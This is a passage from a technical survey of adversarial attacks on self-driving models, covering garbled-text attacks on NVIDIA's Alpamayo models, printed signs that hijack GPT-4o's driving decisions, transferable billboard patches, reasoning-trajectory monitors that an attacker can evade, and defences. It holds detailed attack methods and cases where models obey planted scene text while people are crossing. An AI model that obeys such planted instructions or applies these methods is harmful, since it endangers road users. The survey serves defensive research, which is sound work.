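A broader comparison suggests that results depend heavily on the setting. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence. In a simple motorway simulator, three standard attacks left undefended drivers with at least 96.9% of their normal reward. Some defences reduced reward far more. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones cut the SAC driver's reward to about 16% of normal, and averaging the last three observations cut it to about 54%. The attacks were not planned to cause a crash, and total reward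 can hide collisions, so the results don't show that motorway driving is safe from attack. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 in every combination, which may mean that it hardly responded to its observations.

### From simulated junctions to real cars

The SUMO drivers are much simpler than a real car's software. They control only acceleration, receive exact positions instead of camera images, and have no separate emergency brake. In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues trained the drivers for 12,000 steps, equivalent to 400 full episodes, and one of them crashed in a fifth of its turns even when not under attack. Collision rates of 90% or more for such drivers are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a road.

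The attacker's access is just as unrealistic, because he can alter all 26 numbers independently at exactly the right step. On a real car, those numbers would come from the perception software, so he would have to break into the car's internal data or place something in the scene that caused the right combination of errors at the right instant. STA comes closer to a real car because its drivers use camera images and its disturbance resembles an ordinary network delay, but its attacker must also hold back data inside the car.

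The simulations are more useful for comparing methods under the same conditions. They show that an attacker who can reach a policy's inputs may need only two or three disturbances to cause a crash. A test that applies the same number of disturbances at random times during a drive could easily miss this danger.

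## Garbled text given to a driving model that reasons in words

The driving models in the last section used numbers and camera images as input. Some newer models also accept text, and they write a sentence of reasoning before they plan a path. An attacker may be able to change the car's path by misspelling a few words in the input text.

### A sentence, then a trajectory

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models (VLAs) that NVIDIA has released for researchers. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first, which NVIDIA later renamed Alpamayo 1. According to the model's page, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model takes text, the car's recent positions and images from four cameras as input. It outputs a short reasoning text and a trajectory of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds.

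Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, worked through the released code, which runs in four steps:

1. A vision network converts the images into features.
2. A language network combines these features with the text and the car's recent motion. It then writes the reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually 11 to 20 tokens in all.
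3. An action network starts from a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures and refines it ten times. It draws on the language network's internal values, which reflect the images, the text and the reasoning.
4. Ordinary software converts the result into positions.

The software randomly samples each token of the reasoning and the starting sequence for the action network, so the same images and text can lead to different reasoning and a different path.

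To pick a token, the software divides the language network's scores by a number called the temperature and then applies softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the highest-scoring token more likely. NVIDIA's sample code for a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, sets it to 0.6. Suppose the tokens "Slow" and "Keep" have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and no other token comes close. At a temperature of 0.6, the model begins with "Slow" in about 58 of 100 runs and "Keep" in the other 42, even if nobody has tampered with its inputs. The sample code also fixes the random seed, so it shows only one of the possible outputs.

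The random starting sequence seems to affect the trajectory more than the random choice of words does. Alpamayo 1 normally writes a new reasoning text for each trajectory. When Jeon and colleagues made six trajectories share one text, the trajectories looked about as varied as before, and the best-of-six average displacement error rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres.

### Misspelling the instructions

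*ReasonBreak*, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Qualcomm published in May 2026, tested Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. In this black-box attack, the attacker submits text and sees only the resulting reasoning and trajectory. The attacker may change capitalization, scramble the letters within words and alter single characters, which could turn "output the future trajectory" into "oUtput the futrue trajectpry". The attacker may not add instructions, and the camera images stay the same.

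The researchers chose these changes because speech recognition and other language interfaces make similar errors. But their main tests corrupted the models' default text, two fixed instructions that tell the model it is a driving assistant and ask for reasoning followed by a trajectory. Passengers don't dictate these instructions, so an attacker would have to alter text inside the car's software. A separate test on Alpamayo 1.5 corrupted its navigation commands, which are closer to something a passenger might say. Corrupting them changed the trajectory in 12.4% of scenes, about as often as the main attack (11.5%).

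Correctly spelled instructions with harmful intent had little effect. The average trajectory error on Alpamayo 1 was 0.93 metres with normal text and 0.84 to 0.88 metres with harmful versions. Once the researchers corrupted the spelling, attacks succeeded at similar rates with harmful and normal instructions. The models seem to respond more to how the text is written than to what it asks for.

### A hundred tries per scene

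The open-loop test used 195 recorded scenes. For each scene, the attacker tried up to 100 random corruptions and stopped at the first success. An attack on the trajectory succeeded if it increased the trajectory error by more than 1 metre compared with the model's clean run. For attacks on the reasoning, another language model compared the reasoning from the clean and corrupted runs and scored changes to the object mentioned, its relation to the car, the risk it implied and the planned action. A slowdown attack succeeded if it made the reasoning at least twice as long.

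The collision rates in the table cover only the successful attacks, and compare the clean run with the corrupted one in the same scenes.

| Attacker's goal | Success, Alpamayo 1 | Collisions, clean → corrupted | Success, Alpamayo 1.5 | Collisions, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reasoning overall | 83.6% | 8.6% → 7.7% | 42.2% | 4.9% → 4.9% |
| Change the planned action in the reasoning | 83.2% | 8.3% → 6.9% | 42.9% | 3.6% → 4.8% |
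| At least double the reasoning's length | 24.8% | 9.1% → 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.1% → 10.1% |
| Remove the reasoning | 4.7% | 6.7% → 8.9% | 8.8% | 5.8% → 11.6% |
| Worsen the trajectory | 33.6% | 9.8% → 15.6% | 11.5% | 0% → 10.7% |

Garbled text easily changed the models' reasoning, but this had little consistent effect on collisions. Worsening the trajectory was harder and more dangerous. It also raised the share of runs with a near-encounter from 61.0% to 65.6% on Alpamayo 1 and from 64.5% to 74.2% on Alpamayo 1.5. The definition of a near-encounter must be broad, since most of the clean runs already had one.

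These safety figures come from few scenes. A success rate of 11.5% corresponds to about 22 scenes, so the rise from 0% to 10.7% amounts to two or three collisions. The researchers also selected these runs because their trajectories had become worse, so some increase in danger was likely regardless of what caused the change.

An attacker needs only one success per scene, so repeated tries greatly raise the success rate, as they did for the faked traffic signs. A corruption that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. A success rate of 33.6% after 100 such tries requires only a 0.4% chance of success per try.

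Some scenes were easier to attack than others, though. If every try had a 0.4% chance of success, the successful searches on Alpamayo 1 would have taken about 47 tries on average, but they took 18.6. The attack must therefore have worked quickly in some scenes and failed with nearly every corruption in others. The model may be nearly undecided between two manoeuvres in the more vulnerable scenes, but *ReasonBreak* does not examine this.

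A real attacker could rarely make 100 tries on one scene, because the car keeps moving during the search. The researchers present the open-loop rates as an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve, although more tries or a better search could raise them.

### Longer reasoning and delay

Longer reasoning delays the trajectory, because the action network starts only after the last token. On the NVIDIA workstation that Jeon and colleagues used, Alpamayo 1 generated about 10 tokens per second and took about 4 seconds for one complete output. Doubling a 20-token text would add about 2 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres. The software allows up to 256 tokens, which would take about 25 seconds.

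The delay depends on the hardware. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. At that rate, doubling the length of the reasoning would add less than a tenth of a second, or less than 2 metres of travel. A slowdown attack is therefore a serious threat only if the text becomes many times longer or the car's computer can already barely keep up.

### One random corruption per step

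The closed-loop test is closer to real driving. The researchers ran both models on 50 clips in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator. At each step they gave each model one randomly corrupted text and used whatever trajectory it returned, without searching for a more effective corruption.

To score a clip, they compared the corrupted run with a clean run of the same clip:

$$\Delta_t = D(o'_t, o^{\text{rec}}_t) - D(o_t, o^{\text{rec}}_t)$$

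Here *o*′ₜ is the car's position at step *t* with corrupted text, *o*ₜ is its position with clean text, and *o*ₜ^rec is the recorded car's position at that step. *D* is the distance between two positions. The attack succeeded if the excess deviation Δₜ stayed above 0.5 metres for at least four consecutive steps. The table shows how the success rate depends on that threshold.

| Excess deviation required | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
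|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

The headline rates of 72% and 48% use a lenient threshold. The test compares the car's position with the recorded position at the same moment, so a car on the right path at 10 metres per second is already half a metre off if it runs a twentieth of a second late. A deviation of 3 metres, which is more likely to matter, occurred in 32% and 20% of clips.

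Attacks on the reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper's appendix gives much higher rates, 78% to 90% and 76% to 82% respectively, for what appears to be the same four-step rule, and does not explain the difference. Slowdowns, for which the threshold here was only 25% more tokens, occurred in 8% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 20% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reasoning never disappeared entirely.

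Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions. Under attack, both models left the road or entered the wrong lane 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and did so less often in some runs with corrupted text. *ReasonBreak* attributes these improvements to the model's unstable driving in those clips, but that instability could also explain some of the extra incidents under attack.

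### Corruption or chance?

*ReasonBreak* compares each corrupted run with a single clean run, so it can't fully separate the effect of the corrupted text from the effect of the random draws. Subtracting the clean run's deviation removes errors that the model makes in every run, but not random differences between runs, although *ReasonBreak* states that the subtraction keeps the simulator's variability from counting as success.

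Taking the difference between two runs increases the random variation. Suppose the car's distance from the recorded position at a given step has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres across clean runs. The difference between two independent clean runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 metres. If the variation follows a bell curve, the first run's distance exceeds the second's by more than 0.5 metres in 24% of pairs, and a clip has many steps at which this could happen.

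Chance is an even greater problem in the open-loop test. If a clean run, repeated with new random draws, crossed the 1-metre threshold only 0.4% of the time, 100 repeats would produce at least one "success" in 33% of scenes, which is almost exactly the attack's success rate on Alpamayo 1.

Still, the corruption probably has some effect, because stronger corruption worked better. The success rate against Alpamayo 1's trajectory rose from 24.8% to 39.2% as the researchers raised the strength from 0.1 to 0.7 on their scale, and from 15.4% to 53.0% as the text grew from 12 to 51 tokens. Random draws alone would not produce these trends. But even the weakest corruption achieved most of the usual 33.6%, and the researchers did not report the rate at a strength of zero, where any success would be due to chance.

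To get that number for the open-loop test, the researchers could run each scene 100 more times with clean text and new random draws, then apply the same success rule. Corruption would account for nearly all of the 33.6% if clean text "succeeded" in 2% of scenes, but very little of it if clean text succeeded in 30%.

The researchers could check the closed-loop results without new runs by counting the clips in which the clean run was worse than the corrupted one by the margin used to define a successful attack. If corruption had no effect, this reversed success rate would be about the same as the original, apart from sampling error. A reversed rate of 10%, compared with the original 72%, would be strong evidence of a real effect.

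Other studies of Alpamayo have used better controls. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's reasoning with other text and used the same random seeds for both runs. In open-loop tests, passing the original reasoning through the same replacement process did not change the predicted path, so the process itself had no effect. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) ran each comparison with three seeds and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from the effect of a change in meaning, because any change of wording can move the path slightly.

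### Changed reasoning and unchanged driving

*ReasonBreak* found only a weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and changes in the trajectory. Many corruptions altered the reasoning but barely moved the trajectory, while others moved it far with little change in the reasoning. Chance may explain part of this, since the random starting sequence can move the trajectory without affecting the reasoning.

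Editing the reasoning directly gives a clearer test of whether it influences the path. When Manalu and colleagues changed the decision stated in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, the path moved by an average of 0.64 metres more than it did after a paraphrase. Blanking the camera images moved it by 3.28 metres, about five times as far. For Alpamayo 1, the figures were 0.48 and 3.24 metres. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so an attack that only removes the text may do little harm.

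*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models contradictory reasoning for the same scene, such as emergency braking and fast acceleration. The models still planned nearly identical paths as long as they had camera images or the car's recent motion. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) raised the sampling temperature until the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 became nonsense, but their driving changed only moderately.

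Nguyen and colleagues found that reasoning text had a stronger influence on driving. In an empty simulated street, they repeatedly replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text about a car in the way, and the model drove 20.1 metres less than normal over 5.9 seconds. When a pedestrian stood near the kerb, they inserted text saying that the road was clear, and the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when there was a stopped car in the lane. The reasoning seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak.

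These results are compatible with the smaller effects in the other studies. In Nguyen and colleagues' open-loop test, the text about a car shortened the predicted path by only 0.39 metres over two seconds, but small changes add up when repeated at every step. The simulator's images also differ from the real camera footage in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.

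The effects in these tests were three to five times weaker on Alpamayo 1 than on Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning in Alpamayo 1.5 to make reasoning and action agree, which may have strengthened the link between them. A stronger link makes the reasoning more informative about the driving, but it also gives an attacker who controls the reasoning more influence over the car.

### The reasoning as a safety check

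*Alpamayo-R1* lists safety checks during driving as one possible benefit of written reasoning. For example, a monitor might stop the car if the reasoning became strange. But a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss attacks that change the planned path but not the text. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) tests white-box attacks that do this by altering the camera images.

A monitor can instead check whether the trajectory matches the reasoning. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of reasoning texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, with no attacker involved. They judged a third of the texts unreliable, mostly for misdescribing the scene. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match their trajectories. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

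A mismatch is therefore a useful but crude warning sign. Even a monitor that flagged every mismatch and nothing else would have caught 7 unsafe trajectories and missed 2, while raising alarms on 19 safe ones. The automated monitors were less accurate. Their best version scored 0.65 to 0.82 (out of 1) on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches caught.

Deciding what counts as a mismatch is also difficult. Manalu and colleagues compared the direction in the reasoning, left or right, with the side on which the path ended. The two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo 1, no better than chance. These results may overstate the disagreement, because a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem by measuring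 the path relative to the lane.

An attacker could make such a monitor trigger a needless stop by using corrupted text that changes the model's reasoning but not its path, much as in the underconfidence attacks described earlier. An attack that changes both in the same way would raise no alarm, because the unsafe path would match the reasoning.

### Correcting the text before the model reads it

*ReasonBreak* also tests a defence, a text normalizer that applies fixed rules before the text reaches the model. It converts everything to lower case, removes punctuation and other symbols, tidies the spaces, replaces each misspelled word with the closest match from a small vocabulary, and then restores basic formatting. The rules add almost no delay, whereas correcting the text with another language model would take too long in a moving car.

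With the normalizer, the attack's overall success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasoning fell from 83.6% to 42.8%. The remaining successes could come from words the normalizer failed to repair, from changes it made itself, or from the model's random sampling. Running the normalizer on clean text would help separate these causes. If the normalizer turned every corrupted version into the same text, the attacker's 100 tries would be 100 runs on identical input, differing only by chance.

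The car's software could keep attackers from garbling the default instructions by storing a protected copy and never accepting them from outside. A normalizer is more useful for navigation commands, which change from trip to trip, but a wrong correction to one could be worse than a misspelling. If the normalizer's vocabulary contains both "left" and "next", it could change "lext" to either, since each is one letter away. An attacker who knows its rules could look for misspellings that it turns into the wrong command.

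The researchers did not test the normalizer against attackers who adapt to it, and they state that it does not protect against changes in meaning or attacks on the camera images. A correctly spelled but false command would pass through unchanged.

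## Printed words and patches against vision-language driving models

An attacker who can't reach the text inside a car's software can still put words where its camera will record them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs that tell a vehicle what to do. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, found that a vision-language model often obeys such a sign, even when people are crossing in front of the car. (CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI".)

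### Choosing the words, then their appearance

The driving tests used DriveLM, a method in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about images from six cameras and then outputs an action, such as braking or turning left. Burbano and colleagues ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows which questions the model is given.

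The attack has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short commands, and the researchers test each one on a set of images. The results guide the next proposals, and the stage ends with a list of about ten phrases. The second stage searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most images:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(p,\,g(I_i;\pi)\big)=y_i\right]$$

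*g* adds a sign with properties π to image *I*ᵢ, *f* is the model, *p* is the question and *y*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer matches *y*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. The attacker has no gradient, so a program tries random combinations of properties, keeps the most successful ones and samples similar ones next.

Designing a sign for several images keeps it from depending on one exact view. A related test used signs meant to make a drone land on a crowded roof. Signs designed for a single image succeeded in 84.4% of tries on that image but only 48.4% on new ones. Signs designed for several images succeeded in 72.8% of tries on those images and 71.4% on new ones.

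### Street scenes and a small robot car

For the driving tests, Burbano and colleagues digitally added signs to recorded street scenes from nuScenes. The headline success rate of 81.8% is for GPT-4o on the images they used to design the signs. They also tested the signs on new images and on a small robot car. A second robot car blocked its path, so the correct choice was to stop. They placed a printed sign on or beside the second car, took photographs in different light and positions, and counted how often the model chose to proceed.

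| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street scenes | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the car ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large, but InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the street scenes even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The comparison photographs of the robot car contained no sign, and a sign with a neutral message would have been a better control.

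A success means only that the model named the attacker's chosen action. In the street scenes, that action could be a needless stop or a dangerous move, but the success rate was still high (84.2%) when the attacker wanted the car to proceed. The street scenes were an open-loop test, and the only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

### Recognising the pedestrians and turning anyway

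In one street scene without an attacker's sign, GPT-4o braked for pedestrians. With the sign in view, it still identified the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the traffic signals, but it selected a left turn while people were crossing. Its output justified the turn as following the traffic signals. In the robot test, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that proceeding was safe. An attacker's sign also made it turn left in a scene with a real stop sign.

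In these attacks, the model reads the words correctly but treats part of the scenery as a command, whereas most attacks in earlier sections made a network misread the scene. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this as a problem of authority: a robot must determine both what a text means and what it is allowed to change. Better reading doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. Burbano and colleagues suggest that their signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o reads text better.

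Robot arms have the same weakness. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, showed models photographs of a table with fruit, baskets and a printed note, and asked them to plan a sorting task. The 5,670 trials used 20 hostile notes and a control note reading "Have a nice day!" The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. Spelling out the sorting rule in the operator's command didn't help, and Gemini followed the notes more often with the full rule (41.2% of trials) than with a simpler command (21.3%).

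Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out a limit of the CHAI tests. The DriveLM prompts asked the model what the vehicle should do, and no user instruction conflicted with the sign. The tests therefore show that a sign can influence the model's answer to an open question, but not that it can override an explicit instruction.

### Legible but still sensitive

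Small changes in a sign's appearance can determine whether the attack works. In one scene with pedestrians, GPT-4o stopped despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it proceeded when the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours and left the word unchanged. This single pair of answers is weak evidence, because GPT-4o can answer the same question differently each time.

Tests over many images are more convincing. When the attacker wanted GPT-4o to proceed in the street scenes, phrases from the list in plain, high-contrast colours succeeded in 66.2% of cases. A randomly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded in 58.3%, and optimising both the phrase and the colours raised the rate to 84.2%. In the drone test, optimising the colours made a bigger difference, raising success from 25.5% to 72.8%.

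Burbano and colleagues conclude that words matter more than appearance. The drone tests support this, because a poorly chosen phrase succeeded in only 6.3% of cases even in optimised colours. The driving result is less clear, since the random phrase came from a list the first stage had already filtered. The words probably move the model most of the way towards the attacker's answer, and the colours determine whether the decision margin falls below zero.

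Burbano and colleagues say an attacker could also adjust font, size and position, but their driving tests varied only the words and colours. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) examines how the success of text-in-image attacks changes with font size, rotation, blur and contrast, all of which vary as a car approaches a sign.

### Patches on a bus shelter and a billboard

A patch without words can also mislead these models, but Burbano and colleagues had little success with one. A patch covering 5.5% of the image changed the landing choice of the model LLaVA in only 10% of cases, and even one covering 64% did so in only 40%.

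Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, had much more success against Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three research models built for driving. They used two scenes in the CARLA simulator. In the first, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h and passes a bus shelter with a one-square-metre patch on its advertising panel. The patch is meant to make the model recommend accelerating while someone is crossing. In the second, a car drives at 85 km/h past a billboard with a two-square-metre patch, meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

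The search needs only the models' written answers. At each of 150 steps, a program makes 40 slightly different patches, submits them and measures how close each answer is in meaning to a target sentence, such as one stating that the road is clear. It then adjusts the patch toward the versions whose answers came closest. This takes about 6,000 queries, or 30,000 if each of the five random variations in position and lighting needs a separate query.

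The table shows how often the models recommended the attacker's action and how often their descriptions of the crossing mentioned a pedestrian. The first column gives the combined rate for both scenes.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, motorway | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
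| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

With the patch, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but gave unsafe advice in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, at least 16.6% of them had both a mention and unsafe advice, so a patch can also change the action while leaving the pedestrian in the description. The measure of mentions is crude, because it searches for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing" and would count a statement that the crossing is empty as a mention.

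The patches kept working across consecutive frames, with the longest unbroken run of unsafe advice averaging 6.2 to 7.8 frames, sampled half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring consistent output across three to five frames would fail. They didn't test such a filter, but their reasoning is plausible because the same patch stays in view throughout the approach.

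The motorway figures are hard to reconcile, though. The billboard becomes visible from about 80 metres, which the car covers in 3.4 seconds at 85 km/h. That allows only about seven frames, yet the study reports 8 to 12 per trial and an average run of 7.8 for LeapVAD. The car may have slowed down, or the sampling may have been denser than stated. The study also calls its tests closed-loop but reports only the models' advice and descriptions, not collisions.

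### One patch against several models

Someone who puts a patch on a billboard won't know which model each passing car uses. A follow-up study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025; presented in April 2026), designed a patch for each of the three models and tested each patch on all three. The table shows success rates at the pedestrian crossing.

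| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The study summarises these results as transfer rates of 73% to 91%, where a transfer rate is a patch's success rate on a new model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for. The study lists a transfer rate of 85% from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, but the patch designed for LeapVAD worked slightly better on OmniDrive (72.1%) than on LeapVAD itself (71.7%), so the rate should be just over 100%. Correcting this raises the average from 81.5% to about 84%. A single patch designed for all three models succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of cases.

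The researchers attribute the strong transfer to similar vision encoders. Dolphins and LeapVAD use encoders based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, while OmniDrive uses a variant called EVA-CLIP. But the patch with the highest success rate on a new model was made for LeapVAD and tested on OmniDrive, even though their encoders differ. Three models are too few to establish the cause.

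They are also too few to rank the designs reliably. OmniDrive's success rate at the crossing was 71.8% in the first study and 84.4% in the second. That difference is larger than most of the differences between models. The first study describes sending queries only to Dolphins during the search, so its patches may not have been designed for OmniDrive.

Faint noise transfers between models much less well than these patches. Chang and colleagues altered whole images by up to 16/255 per pixel to impose a misleading goal on Qwen2.5-VL. The attack succeeded in 94.2% of cases on that model, but only 3.3% on InternVL and 1.3% on GPT-4o. Legible text may transfer more easily because any model that can read may respond to it. Some teams put text in images for this reason in a competition to attack driving models, one of which was hidden from the entrants, according to *Technical Report on the CVPR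 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026).

### Breaking the links between frames

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, October 2026) describes an attack on what a model infers from the order of frames, such as whether a car stopped before or after a pedestrian crossed. The attack alters the pixels of recorded driving videos in two stages. The first changes the areas around detected objects so that each frame matches its caption less well. The second changes areas where objects have moved and makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike. The attacker designs the changes on substitute models and never queries the target.

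The researchers tested 800 videos from the BDD100K driving dataset and 85 scenes from nuScenes.

| Target model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

These rates are a poor measure of how the attacks affect driving, because an attack counts as a success if the model's descriptions before and after it share less than half of their words. A change from "The car slows for a pedestrian" to "The vehicle brakes because someone is crossing" would count as a success, although both sentences mean the same thing. A change from "The light is red and the car must stop" to "The light is green and the car must go" is dangerous but would count as a failure, because the sentences share six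 of their ten different words.

As in *ReasonBreak*, Bin Jahlan and colleagues ran each model only once on the original video and once on the altered one, so the results can't separate the attack's effect from chance. The second stage adds more pixel changes as well as a new goal, and some of the gain may come from the larger changes. On BDD100K, the structural similarity between original and altered frames, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.93 to 0.82.

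Dolphins, the only one of the three models built for driving, resisted best when both stages were used. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that specialised training gives some protection, but it did not protect Dolphins from the bus-shelter patch, which targeted a particular action.

### How far the test models resemble deployed cars

None of these studies tested a production car. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models that were asked driving questions, and Burbano and colleagues leave models trained for driving to future work. Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD are closer to the task, but Fernandez and colleagues chose them partly because their code is public and they use only cameras. A car with lidar or a separate emergency brake could still stop for the pedestrian. The traffic-sign attacks described earlier succeeded on research models but mostly failed on commercial cars, so these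 results may not carry over either.

A sign's effect also depends on how the model produces its action. DriveLM names an action in words, so a sign that changes the words changes the decision directly. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo instead uses a separate action network to produce the trajectory. A sign would have to influence that network strongly to change the path, and editing Alpamayo's written reasoning usually moved the path only modestly.

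Newer general-purpose models are still vulnerable to text in images. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports attack success rates of 47% on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in tests unrelated to driving. But more capable models aren't consistently more or less susceptible. In Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 read the text in images well but almost never acted on it, whether it was misleading or helpful.

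### Separating signs from commands

The simplest defence is to hide all text from the model. This stopped every attack in Samarakoon and colleagues' sorting task, but a car has to read speed limits, detour signs and the boards that road workers hold up. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, masks only text that looks suspicious, which keeps more of the useful text but depends on telling malicious text from useful text. In the sorting task, warning the model about notes was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a second check of the plan was 85% to 100% effective.

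Chang and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a sign reading "TURN RIGHT". The same words may guide a car around a roadblock or send it off a cliff. Their defence uses three models. The first lists the instructions visible in the scene, the second judges whether to follow them or the user, and the third makes the plan. The table shows how often plans moved towards the goal of a helpful or misleading sign.

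| Planning model | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, with defence | Misleading, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 8.0% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% |

Without the judging step, when the researchers only listed the visible instructions for Gemini, it followed misleading ones in 36.0% of cases instead of 5.5%. The main test scenarios were image editing and household tasks, where a misleading instruction is often easy to spot because it is unrelated to the task. A false detour sign on a road would look much more like a genuine instruction. Running three models in sequence would also delay each decision.

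Defences against patches look for unusual pixels instead of suspicious meaning. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that reconstructs each image and flags the parts it reproduces badly. If the errors are concentrated in one area, the software greys that area out. If they are spread across the image, it adds corrective text to the model's prompt. The average improvement was only 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against whole-image noise. A cleanly printed sign might pass this check because it can look like any other sign.

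Combining several driving models gave limited protection too. In their transfer study, Fernandez and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases when they combined the models' predictions. A majority vote can even raise the success rate if a patch misleads each model more than half the time. For example, a patch that misleads each of three models in 65% of cases, independently of the others, misleads the majority in 72%.

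## Defences inside the network: added noise and adversarial training

Combining models gives little protection when the same patch misleads all of them. Engineers can instead try to make each network less sensitive to attacks by training it on attacked inputs or by adding random noise while it runs. Yan and Yin single out one method of each kind as promising: adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training has withstood strong attacks but makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Randomized smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, but only against changes far smaller than those in most attacks on cars.

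### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues developed, first makes each training image as misleading as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

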